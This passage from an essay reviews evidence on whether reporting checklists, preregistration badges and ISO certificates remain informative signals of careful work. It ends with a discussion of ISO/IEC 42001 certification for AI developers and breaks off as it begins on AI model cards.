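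Many authors also cite PRISMA as a guide to conducting a review, although it is a guideline for reporting one. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) examined how 200 reviews described their use of PRISMA. It found that 55.5% used it outside its scope, typically to guide the conduct of the review, and only 20.5% clearly used it for reporting. Some authors wrote that PRISMA had guided their database search, although it contains no advice on which databases to search. The same confusion appeared in the 2014 sample, where 45 of the 87 reviews that mentioned a reporting guideline said it had guided the conduct of the review. Many authors therefore encourage readers, probably unintentionally, to mistake "we followed PRISMA" for a sign of sound methods.

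### Do the ticks match the papers?

The most direct test of whether authors fill in their checklists truthfully used CONSORT, the equivalent checklist for randomised trials. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) picked 12 trials at random from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six trials needed a specialised version of CONSORT but had not used it. For the other six, they compared the checklist with the article on six core items, and only one trial was consistent on all of them.

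One team had ticked the checklist item on concealing which treatment a participant would get next. They wrote only that a card "was picked blindly for each participant", which doesn't explain how anyone kept the allocation hidden. They may well have believed this was enough. Blanco and colleagues think that some authors misunderstand the items, and that editors and reviewers may feel reassured just by seeing a completed form.

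Twelve trials is a tiny sample. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* reports a similar finding from only three checklists, where authors had marked matters such as the animals' health as "not relevant" or left them out. Neither result gives a usable error rate or concerns PRISMA itself, but they show that a false tick can get through peer review at journals that require the form.

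### A randomised trial of asking for a checklist

The best evidence on what happens when a journal asks for a checklist also comes from outside systematic reviews. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested such a request at the journal *PLOS ONE*, using the ARRIVE reporting guideline for animal experiments. Between March and June 2015, their trial, known as IICARus, randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to normal handling (844) or to an email telling the authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item (845). Authors who didn't reply got one more request, but their manuscripts went ahead even if they ignored it, and nobody checked the completed checklists against the manuscripts.

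The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained assessors scored each paper without knowing its group, and a third settled disagreements. No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem out of 38. The checklist group did significantly better on only one subitem, which covered the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting. In that group, 74% of papers described these conditions, compared with 52% in the control group.

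The checklist may have had a small effect. Papers in the checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 subitems, though mostly by a few points, and Hair and colleagues had designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. In an exploratory analysis, 42% of papers in the checklist group reported whether animals were assigned to groups at random, compared with 29% in the control group. Reporting of blinded assessment, which matters just as much for avoiding bias, was 19% in both groups. The median manuscript spent nine days in the editorial office with the checklist and six without it.

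Because authors were chosen at random to receive the request, the trial measures how producing a checklist affects reporting, and that effect was small. It can't show whether authors who volunteer a checklist are more careful than those who don't. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed form, but the typical paper met only about 40% of the subitems. A compulsory form is therefore unlikely to do much to distinguish careful authors from careless ones.

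Checking by editors or peer reviewers might change this. Hair and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which using reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final manuscripts. They also cite before-and-after studies at the *Nature* journals, where reporting improved more than at comparable journals under a compulsory checklist with substantial editorial involvement. In the 2014 sample of reviews, Cochrane status was also far more reliably associated with more complete reporting than a claim to have used PRISMA was. Cochrane's editors hold authors to its standards, and its software prompts authors for the details.

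### A formality, or a modest success?

The mismatched CONSORT forms, the *PLOS ONE* trial and the low scores of reviews that claim to follow PRISMA are all consistent with the checklist being a formality, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling. They don't show that it became one over time, which would require evidence that PRISMA users once stood out more than they do now.

Two comparisons of PRISMA users and non-users give only weak evidence on whether the checklist has lost its signal. In the 2014 sample of treatment reviews from outside Cochrane, authors who said they had used PRISMA reported nearly all of 26 characteristics more often than authors who hadn't. In the emergency medicine journals a decade later, the gap was significant on only one of 41 items. The signal could have eroded, but the difference between the two results could just as well come from the different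 fields, the different scoring or the fact that the later study had only 31 users.

The other reading is that reporting improved modestly but the quality of the reviews themselves, which PRISMA never measured, did not. The improvement in reporting is well supported for the decade to 2014, although PRISMA was only one of several possible causes. The data don't establish that quality failed to improve, though there was certainly plenty of poor practice in 2014. Only 16% of the reviews with a meta-analysis took the risk of bias into account in the analysis. Of the 93 reviews that formally tested for publication bias (the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished), 40 had too few studies for the test to be suitable.

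But some measures of conduct rose as well. The median review searched four databases in 2014, up from three, and the table above shows many more teams assessing the risk of bias. Even these figures depend on what the authors reported, so a team that began assessing bias would look the same as one that had always done so but had just begun to report it.

On this evidence, a completed PRISMA checklist is a weak sign of full reporting and gives very little indication of whether the review is sound. Nobody knows whether it used to be a stronger sign. In 2016, Page and colleagues proposed a first step towards judging methods separately from reporting, which was to reassess their 2014 sample with ROBIS, a tool for judging the risk of bias in a review as a whole.

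## Do preregistration badges identify more reliable studies?

A PRISMA checklist describes a finished review, so readers can't use it to find out whether the authors changed their plans. Preregistration gives readers an earlier document to compare with the article. This is most useful where researchers have many choices to make. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, give the examples of how many people to recruit, how to treat outlying data and which other variables to include in the analysis. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the data can keep trying options until one gives the result they want, or can drift towards that result without meaning to.

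By convention, a test of a treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of giving a "statistically significant" result. If a researcher runs five independent tests of such treatments, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. (Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.) Psychologists call trying several analyses to get a significant result p-hacking. They also worry about HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), where researchers notice a pattern in the data and write the article as if they had predicted it. Claesen and colleagues cite a project that repeated 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 had significant results, but only 36 of the repeats did.

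A detailed plan takes away most of this freedom. In *Preregistration of Research Plans*, *Psychological Science* asked authors to specify their participants, materials, procedures, measures, rules for excluding data, analyses and predictions. They could still depart from the plan if they explained why, for example because the data had an unexpected shape and needed a different test.

### What it took to earn a badge

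The journal invited authors to apply for the badge after accepting their article. An article needed only one preregistered study to qualify, even if it reported several studies. According to the same guidance, the main grounds for refusing a badge were a plan too vague to show what the authors had decided in advance and too little evidence that they had finalised it before analysing the data.

The journal doesn't seem to have enforced this strictly. Claesen and colleagues collected all 23 articles it published with the badge between February 2015 and November 2017, and their 38 plans. They report that nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. They had to set aside 11 plans. For four, they couldn't be sure which document was the final plan, or couldn't find it where the authors said it was. The other seven lacked basic information. Six didn't include a statistical analysis, and three didn't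 give a sample size.

### Did the articles follow the plans?

That left 27 studies from 16 articles. Two raters compared each study with its plan on six points: the research question, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis. Only two studies followed the plan on all six. One departed from it and disclosed every change. The other 24 (89%) had at least one change that the article didn't fully disclose, and for nine of these the article disclosed none of the changes. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies), where p-hacking is easy.

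These figures may sound worse than they are. Claesen and colleagues counted all deviations equally and didn't check whether any of them altered a study's conclusions. When the studies' authors saw the assessments, some replied that reviewers had asked for the changes, or that they had left out details too routine to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address. The raters changed 14 of their 162 judgments after this feedback. Claesen and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of deliberate concealment. Still, a reader who took the badge to mean that the authors had reported the study as planned would usually have been wrong.

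Later work on much larger samples reached similar conclusions. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared 300 psychology studies from 40 journals with their preregistrations. Each study had earned a badge from a journal or a prize from the Center for Open Science. The plans often lacked methodological detail, and the studies frequently deviated from them without disclosing it, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. Plans written on more comprehensive templates usually had enough detail for someone else to carry out more of the study.

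Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found a preregistration for 382 (27%) of 1,403 psychology meta-analyses published in 2021. They randomly sampled 100 of these and checked 23 decisions in each, most of them taken from PRISMA's companion checklist for protocols. The median plan covered 13 of the 23. All 100 articles deviated from their plans, with medians of nine total deviations and eight undisclosed ones. Most of these meta-analyses were registered in PROSPERO, a registry for reviews, so the study is about preregistration in general, not badges.

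Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues also counted it as a deviation when an article described a decision that its plan hadn't mentioned. Many of the deviations on publication bias were like this. They didn't contradict the plan, but the researchers could have chosen their method after seeing the results. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues' own article has a preregistration badge, and they posted a full list of their deviations, so the badge can accompany the behaviour it was meant to reward.

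Vague plans also make adherence hard to score. When Claesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether a study had departed from its plan, they recorded no deviation, which they admit was unfair to researchers who had written precise plans. A plan to "exclude outliers" is much harder to violate than a plan to exclude anyone slower than three seconds. The same is true of vague and precise thresholds that an AI developer sets before a safety test. Counting deviations alone would therefore reward researchers for committing to less.

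### Did authors learn to game the badge?

*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that badges turned preregistration from a useful tool into a goal in itself. Its title refers to a warning by the social scientist Donald Campbell, similar to Goodhart's, that people distort a measure once others use it to make decisions. The paper predicts that researchers will "preregister" studies whose results they already know, and that readers will put false trust in fragile findings.

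The deviation studies offer little support for the first prediction. An author who wrote the plan after seeing the results would make it match the article, and few articles match their plans. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues make a similar argument about authors who update a protocol to hide changes. They found 35 meta-analyses whose authors had updated the protocol after finishing or submitting the study, but Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues compared articles only with earlier versions of the protocols and still found widespread deviations. Carelessness or the ordinary difficulty of planning research explains this pattern better than skilful gaming does.

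There is also little sign of a decline over time. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found no change in how detailed the plans were or how well articles matched them. In gambling research, *Preregistration specificity and adherence* (Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues, 2024) found improvement between 2017 and 2020, although 13 of the 20 articles checked still had undeclared deviations. These periods are short, and 20 articles is a small sample. But since the earliest badged articles already had the same problems, the badge was probably a weak guarantee from the start, rather than becoming one as more authors learned to earn it.

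### Badged studies and similar ones without a plan

A badge could still be useful to readers if badged studies are better than others, even when their authors don't follow the plans closely. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, tested this by matching 193 of the preregistered studies with 193 that had no preregistration. Each match was from the same year and came from a database's list of related articles, ranked by shared references. If preregistration prevents p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer positive results and smaller effects.

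On average, 69% of the results in a preregistered study were positive, compared with 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Statistical reporting errors didn't differ significantly either. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. More of them also based the sample size on a power analysis (55% against 23%), which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

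So the badge did carry some signal, because a reader who saw one could expect a bigger sample, and small samples are one reason findings fail to replicate. But articles report their sample size anyway, so the badge adds little for anyone who reads that far. It would be more useful if it revealed something readers can't see, such as how many analyses the authors tried, but the comparison found nothing on this.

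The result on p-hacking isn't conclusive. If the share of positive results in other studies is 68%, the 99% confidence interval for the difference allows a share of about 55% to 79% in preregistered studies. The team also had to count results differently in the two groups. In preregistered studies they counted the result for each planned hypothesis, while in the others they counted nearly everything in the results section, which may have included minor tests that were less likely to give positive results. Adjusting for sample size made no difference, which matters because larger samples detect more real effects and could have hidden a benefit by raising the share of positive results.

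Results were different in research on links between the brain and psychological traits. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies, 26 of which mentioned a preregistration. Of those 26, 81% reported at least one significant link, compared with 97% of the rest, and their samples were no larger. Preregistration may have restrained p-hacking in that field, but the 26 also included all three replications among the 515, and the difference amounts to about four studies.

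Authors choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more conscientious to begin with. This makes it hard to measure how much preregistration itself improves a study. But a badge can still be a useful signal to a reader choosing which article to trust, because the reader doesn't need to know whether preregistration made the study more reliable.

None of these comparisons measured reliability directly. To do that, researchers would have to repeat a sample of badged and unbadged studies and see which results held up.

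### Why *Psychological Science* dropped its badges

*Psychological Science* had awarded 296 preregistration badges by the end of 2022. It stopped offering them, along with its badges for open data and open materials, for manuscripts submitted from 1 January 2024, when Simine Vazire became editor-in-chief. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* attributes the change largely to growing evidence that authors reported deviations from their plans inconsistently, and often minimally. It also notes that an article could get a preregistration badge even if its plan contained little detail. Eric Eich, the editor who introduced the badges, had meant them as a temporary incentive.

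Vazire announced the change with Tom Hardwicke, a senior editor and a co-author of the meta-analysis study. Both said they still valued preregistration, but they replaced the badge with requirements for all authors. *Psychological Science* now requires every empirical article to state whether the authors preregistered each study, which parts they preregistered and whether they deviated from the plan. The journal strongly recommends a table of deviations, and says that deviations "almost always" occur. Authors must also share their data, materials and analysis scripts unless they have a good reason not to. Before final acceptance, a team of specialist editors checks these disclosures and reruns the analysis to see whether it produces the numbers in the paper.

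Rerunning the analysis catches mistakes and missing data, but a p-hacked result would pass because the authors' script would reproduce it. To catch p-hacking, the journal relies on editors and reviewers, who are supposed to judge how seriously each deviation from a preregistered plan could have biased the result. They are also supposed to scrutinise studies without a plan just as closely. Vazire's reason was that scrutinising only preregistered studies would give researchers an incentive not to preregister. Publishing a plan lets critics find every departure from it, and researchers could avoid that by not publishing one.

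Editors may not do this consistently. In a survey the association describes, 34 psychology journal editors said they checked adherence to the plan about 65% of the time. About a third said they had no formal way of checking for deviations. The editors also said that a reported deviation wouldn't change their view of a manuscript much, but that they would react badly to discovering an unreported one. If that's true, authors have little to lose by disclosing deviations, and simply giving them a form for doing so may help. None of the deviation studies above covers articles submitted under the new rules.

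The journal could have kept the badge and made it harder to earn. *Reflections on Preregistration* recommends defining core criteria for a complete preregistration and giving badges only to articles that meet them. That would have made the badge more informative, but somebody would have had to read all the plans, which is also the laborious part of the new system. Once editors have read a plan, they can use what they learned to decide whether to publish.

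### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect their data. *Psychological Science* once declined such submissions but now accepts them. Reviewers first judge the research question, the methods and whether the plan is detailed enough for someone else to follow exactly. If they are satisfied, the journal accepts the article in principle and registers the plan. After the researchers run the study and submit the results, reviewers check that they kept to the plan. The journal publishes the article whatever the results, provided that the study passes its quality checks and the researchers interpret it sensibly. Even a small unapproved deviation can lead to rejection. Researchers may add unplanned analyses, but only in a separate section labelled as exploratory.

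In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles, looking at the first hypothesis each article tested. Of the ordinary articles, 96% reported support for it, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

| Studies compared | What the researchers counted | Preregistered | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge and prize winners in psychology | Average share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
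| Brain association studies | Studies with at least one significant link | 81% | 97% |
| Registered Reports in psychology | Articles that supported their first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |

The rows count different things, so only the gap within each row is meaningful, and even that is a rough guide. But the gap for Registered Reports is far larger than the others. A similar result comes from parapsychology, which studies claims such as telepathy. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes an early form of Registered Reports that parapsychologists used long before mainstream psychologists did, and cites research showing that these reports had fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

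Checking the plan probably helps, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between Registered Reports and ordinary articles. Reviewers can send back a vague plan while the authors can still improve it, and authors have less room to drift from the plan when they know the same journal will compare it with the article. But Registered Reports also guarantee publication, so a researcher gains much less from a positive result. In Frankel and Kartik's model, these lower stakes reduce gaming. The guarantee also keeps null results from disappearing, whereas ordinary journals may reject them or authors may never submit them. Some of the gap therefore comes from null results missing among ordinary articles, rather than from p-hacking.

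Self-selection matters much more here than for the badge, because the question is now whether other fields should copy the procedure. Researchers might choose a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to retest another researcher's finding, since they can publish even a null result. Those studies would produce fewer positive results in any format. Someone with a safe hypothesis and a tight deadline has less reason to wait for a review of the plan. We therefore can't treat the 52-point gap as the effect of checking, and it would probably shrink if a journal required everyone to use the format.

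Registered reports need checking too. Claesen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which Hardwicke and Ioannidis found that some of the plans journals had accepted in principle weren't publicly available. Readers of those articles had to trust that the reviewers had compared the article with the plan.

### When registration is compulsory

Clinical trials offer a way around self-selection, because many countries legally require even careless or reluctant researchers to register them. Heirene and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin as evidence that registration led to more published null results, and perhaps to fewer false positives. But comparing trials from before and after a rule can mislead, because other things may have changed in the same years. For example, if standard treatments had improved, new drugs would have been less likely to beat them, and null results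 would have become more common even if researchers were no more honest.

Registering a trial also doesn't guarantee that its authors report what they registered. Claesen and colleagues describe outcome switching as prevalent in clinical trials. A team might register deaths as its main outcome, find no difference, and then present an improvement in blood pressure as the main result. Anyone can catch this by comparing the published paper with the original plan in the registry. In 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues reported on a project that set out to correct 58 misreported trials as they appeared. Journals had published those trials even though their editors and reviewers could have made the same comparison.

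## Does ISO certification mean less once most firms have it?

In ISO certification, an outside auditor compares what a firm wrote with what it did, rather than leaving this to editors or readers. The auditor visits before the firm gets a certificate and keeps returning afterward, and the firm may spend months preparing. A careless firm should find this harder to imitate than a checklist or a badge.

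Certificates have also had time to spread, since ISO launched its quality standard in 1987 and its environmental standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. ISO counted about 320,000 ISO 14001 certificates in its 2014 survey, and the number had roughly doubled by 2024. In some industries most suppliers now have a certificate, so researchers can study whether firms that certified late are as good as those that certified early.

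### What the auditor checks

To get an ISO 14001 certificate, a firm has to write an environmental policy, work out how its operations affect the environment, set measurable targets, monitor its progress and correct what goes wrong. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), a study of multinational companies, describes these steps, along with internal audits and management reviews. Because the firm sets its own targets, a certified factory can pollute more than an uncertified one, as long as it follows its system for managing pollution.

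ISO 9001 does the same for quality. Su, Dhanorkar and Linderman (2015), in *A competitive advantage from the implementation timing of ISO management standards*, point out that the two standards have the same requirements for document control, training, auditing and monitoring. But even specialists can treat certification of a management system as assurance about the product. Su and colleagues write that customers of a certified business "will be assured a base level of quality performance", which is more than the auditor has checked.

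The firm chooses and pays its certification body, and experiments in other industries have found that this arrangement can make auditors more lenient. The auditor must have no other ties to the firm. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, auditors visit ISO 9001 firms every year and the certificate lasts three years. A certificate usually covers a single site, so a company with 40 factories can truthfully call itself certified when only some of them are.

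### Early and late adopters

*The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015) uses inspection records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a better source than the managers' reports or company accounts that most studies of certification rely on. The FDA inspects medical device factories whether or not they are certified, and records where they break its rules on procedures. Plants certified under ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001, did better in these inspections than similar plants without a certificate. The lead was larger for plants certified early than for those certified late. Compliance also slipped in the years after certification.

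A buyer of medical devices would therefore have had reason to trust a late joiner's certificate less than an early joiner's, and to trust any certificate less as it aged, despite the repeat audits. But the late joiners' lead may have been smaller because uncertified plants improved, not because late joiners were careless. In 1996 the FDA rewrote its quality rules for device makers, drawing heavily on ISO 9001, so uncertified plants had to adopt many of the same procedures. FDA inspectors also checked procedures, which the certificate covers, so their findings don't show whether certified plants made devices that failed less often.

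The other evidence on timing comes mostly from profits. Benner and Veloso (2008), in *ISO 9000 practices and financial performance*, followed car-parts suppliers over time. Once most of the industry had adopted ISO 9000, late adopters no longer gained financially from it. This could be because car makers had stopped learning anything from the certificate. It could also be because certification had cut every supplier's costs, and competition then forced suppliers to pass the savings on to car makers, so nobody's profits rose.

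Su and colleagues studied firms in five industries, all of which eventually adopted ISO 14001. Firms that adopted it one standard deviation earlier than their rivals had a return on assets about 0.3 percentage points higher the next year and 0.4 points higher the year after. In the more competitive industries the gain reached 0.75 points after two years, and in the less competitive ones there was none. Early adopters gained only if they already had plenty of experience with ISO 9001, and those without it did worst of all. The study didn't measure pollution, so it doesn't show whether late adopters polluted more.

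Casadesús and Karapetrovic (2005), in *Has ISO 9000 lost some of its lustre?*, surveyed 283 Catalan companies in 1998 and 399 in 2002. They found that the benefits managers saw in ISO 9000 had fallen significantly, though most still thought it worthwhile overall. The two samples were different, so the drop may reflect the kind of firm that joined after 1998 rather than disappointment among the early ones. The costs of getting and keeping the certificate had also fallen substantially. Because a firm either has the certificate or doesn't, buyers can't respond to the lower costs by asking for more, as the employers in Spence's example could.

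Two other surveys cast doubt on the idea that early adopters want a better factory and late ones want the certificate. Naveh, Marcus and Moon (2004), in *Implementing ISO 9000*, surveyed 1,150 quality managers and found that learning mattered more than timing. Early firms did well if they learned from their own experience, and later ones did well if they learned from other people's. Allur, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Casadesús (2014), in *Internalization of ISO 9001*, used a 2011 survey of 110 Spanish early adopters that had first been surveyed in 1999. Organisations that had adopted the standard for internal reasons didn't use it more in their daily work than the others or benefit more from it. Greater daily use did predict greater benefits in the long run.

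I give the most weight to the FDA inspections, because the inspectors had no stake in the certificate. Their results suggest that certification became somewhat less informative in one industry. The profit studies are consistent with such a decline but can be explained without it.

### A climate programme with no auditor

Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme for American electric utilities, shows in more detail which firms join late. The US Department of Energy and the industry's trade groups set it up in the mid-1990s, when utilities feared new rules on greenhouse gases. Each member promised to cut, avoid or absorb emissions, chose its own target and reported on its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but couldn't punish anyone, and members could leave at any time.

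*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 132 large utilities. 62 of them had helped negotiate a voluntary environmental programme and signed up at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than the utilities that never joined, but the late joiners did not. The 83 members as a group did not differ significantly from non-members in their reductions.

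Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. The first figure is hard to believe. In their worked example, an early joiner's emissions rate falls 70%, from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. This matches the 14.1% only if that figure is the average annual fall over five years. A utility with existing power stations could hardly cut its emissions rate by 70% in that time, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size.

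It is also unclear how much of the difference came from joining. The study first estimated each utility's chance of joining early or late from circumstances such as its size, its past spending on pollution controls and how its state's members of Congress voted on the environment. It then checked whether utilities with a higher chance of joining early had lower emissions. This is supposed to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the kind of firm that joins. But a utility under political pressure might have cut its emissions anyway, and this method would count some of that cut as an effect of the programme.

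Early joiners had spent more on pollution controls than non-members before the programme began, while late joiners had spent less. Whatever the cause, a reader trying to pick out the cleaner utilities could treat early joining as a good sign about past efforts and late joining as, if anything, a bad one. With only 21 late joiners, this is far from certain, but a list of members without joining dates would not have shown the difference at all.

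Some of the late joiners probably signed because staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the programme began, the non-profit Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly for "failing to participate" in the programme. When outsiders treat not signing as evidence that a firm pollutes, even a firm that has done nothing to cut its emissions has a strong reason to sign. Outsiders could have used the members' own emissions figures instead, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho find it puzzling that stakeholders paid so little attention to those figures.

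An ISO certificate should remain a more reliable signal than membership in Climate Challenge, because an auditor can refuse to grant it. How much more reliable depends on whether the auditor can tell a system that works from one that is only well documented.

### Certified firms that carry on as before

Several studies have looked for gaps between certification and practice at certified firms. In *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, Yin and Schmeidler (2009) surveyed American holders of ISO 14001 certificates. They found that sites implemented the standard in very different ways, which affected how strongly certification was associated with better environmental performance.

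A 2011 study by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared toxic emissions at 72 American facilities and found no significant difference between certified and uncertified ones. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so a customer would need to see how a site used the standard to tell them apart. Seventy-two facilities is a small sample, so the comparison may have missed a modest signal from the certificate.

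Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply with the standard based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected. Certified firms had less reason to comply when nobody monitored them.

*The dark side of ISO 14001* (Ferrón Vílchez, 2017) reaches the harsher conclusion that firms which behave "symbolically" are more likely to get certified. It uses an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development survey in which managers at 1,961 factories in seven countries said whether their factory had reduced each of five kinds of environmental impact, such as solid waste and local air pollution, in the past three years. The study counted a factory as symbolic if it had improved on no more than two of the five and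 its manager called corporate image a very important reason for its environmental practices. In the statistical model, symbolic factories had 1.69 times the odds of holding an ISO 14001 certificate.

In the raw numbers, by contrast, certified factories were less likely to be symbolic by this definition (154 of 645, or 24%) than uncertified ones (381 of 1,316, or 29%). The model's result differs because it also adjusts for the number of improvements and the importance of image, which are the two parts of the definition. This leaves the narrower finding that, among factories that had improved little, those that cared a lot about their image were more likely to be certified. Caring about image made hardly any difference among factories that had improved a lot.

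This suggests that some firms get certified for appearances, but it doesn't show that certified factories made fewer improvements than the rest. In the same model, each additional area of improvement raised the odds of being certified by 47%, so a certificate was a sign of more improvement, at least by the managers' own account. The study's claim that symbolic behaviour raises the probability of certification by 62.84% misreads the odds ratio of 1.69. For a factory with the average 33% chance of being certified, that ratio would raise the chance to about 45%.

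### Firms that did improve

A good deal of evidence also favours certification. A 2005 paper by Charles Corbett and colleagues studied publicly traded American manufacturers between 1987 and 1997. They matched each firm that got its first ISO 9000 certificate with uncertified firms in the same industry that had been similar in size or profitability. The certified firms' financial performance then improved significantly more, although the size and timing of the gain depended on how the team chose the comparison firms.

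David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) used a similar design on nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than matched companies that didn't. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, workforces and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't.

Both studies compared the same firms before and after certification, which is much better than comparing two groups once. But matching can't remove every difference between firms that certify and firms that don't. A firm that expects to lose its main customer next year is unlikely to spend money on a certificate, so some of the difference in survival probably comes from who applies. Corbett's data end in 1997, when certificates were still fairly new in the United States, so his result may describe only early adopters. It doesn't conflict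 with the finding that late adopters gained nothing.

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* covers a much later period, following 512 multinationals outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022 and measuring how widely each had adopted ISO 14001. Companies with broader adoption used less energy per unit of output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy and got more of their energy from renewable sources. They didn't emit less per unit of non-renewable energy, so they hadn't made their fossil fuels any cleaner. The analysis accounts for each company's past performance and for lasting differences between companies. But a company could still have certified more sites as part of an energy-saving drive, and the drive rather than the standard would then have caused the improvement. Still, a link 17 years or more after the standard came out would be surprising if late certificates were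 only for show.

The same study reviews 16 earlier ones that measured ISO 14001's environmental effects with real quantities instead of managers' opinions. Their results are badly divided, and they seem to depend on the method:

| Method | Studies | Certified sites or firms did better | No significant difference | Mixed | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared averages for certified and uncertified | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
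| Statistical model | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Followed certified plants only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four studies in the top row controlled for nothing, which is a fair reason to ignore them if the question is whether certification causes improvement. But their plain comparison of certified and uncertified plants is close to what a customer choosing between two suppliers faces. The customer should adjust only for what is already visible, such as the supplier's size and industry. The studies' small samples are a better reason for caution. Each covered between 72 and 126 plants or firms, so they could easily have missed a real difference. One of the two models that found no difference used a much larger sample of 7,899 American plants between 1995 and 2001.

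The 16 studies also disagree about what happens as certificates age. Among 242 American electronics plants, emissions were lower the longer a plant had operated under ISO 14001, the opposite of the slippage that Gray and colleagues saw in medical devices. Among 229 heavily polluting Italian plants, the standard's effect was stronger in the short run. Among 2,690 South Korean plants, certification reduced energy efficiency, the only clearly negative result. Favourable results don't become less common over time. They include studies published in 2005 and 2022, but these cover countries and pollutants too different to establish a trend.

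Certification seems to affect production in many firms, and its signal is modest and uneven. In the one industry where outside inspectors provided the measure, the signal weakened for firms that certified late. I don't think the evidence supports the stronger claim that a certificate becomes worthless once most firms have one.

### The certificate for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI. Auditors look for an AI policy, people with clear responsibility for it, a procedure for assessing risks, and an assessment of how the organisation's systems could affect individuals and society. They then check records and interview staff to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. An annex lists 38 controls on topics such as data quality and documentation. The organisation can leave some out if it explains why they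 don't apply.

The standard sets no pass mark for models and no threshold for how dangerous a capability has to be before a developer should hold a model back. An auditor could object if a developer had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but would have much less ground to object if the developer followed its procedure and released a model that a more cautious company would have kept.

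Like Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft have certificates. Each certificate, like a factory's ISO 14001 certificate, covers a stated scope, which may be narrower than the announcement suggests. Amazon's first, from 2024, covered four of its cloud services. Microsoft obtained one in 2025 for 365 Copilot, an office assistant that ran on models OpenAI had trained. It covered how Microsoft managed the product, and an auditor could grant it without examining how OpenAI had tested the models.

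No study seems to have tested whether certified developers make safer models. Such a study would be hard to do because there are few frontier developers and little time has passed. The nearest substitute is the record of the older standards. If early adopters are the serious ones, as among the utilities and the device makers, then an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be most informative about now. But early adoption may have more to do with paperwork experience. Su and colleagues found that firms with more ISO 9001 certificates tended to adopt ISO 14001 earlier, which they attribute to the standards being similar enough for a firm to reuse what it has learned.

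Large cloud companies already hold many certificates, including ones for information security, and employ staff to obtain them. Adding one for AI costs them relatively little, whether or not they are careful with AI. A small laboratory that tests its models thoroughly but has never been through an ISO audit would find it much more expensive. In Spence's terms, the certificate costs experienced firms less than careful ones. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, it reflects a good deal of γ, a firm's ability to game the measure, along with η, what the firm would do without an incentive to signal.

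## Do AI model cards and system cards still tell readers which developers are careful?

Outsiders can compare the contents of model cards and system cards, whereas an ISO certificate looks the same whoever holds it. Several teams have made such comparisons since 2023. Most measured how much developers disclose, because that is much easier to measure than how careful developers are.

### Almost every popular model has a card

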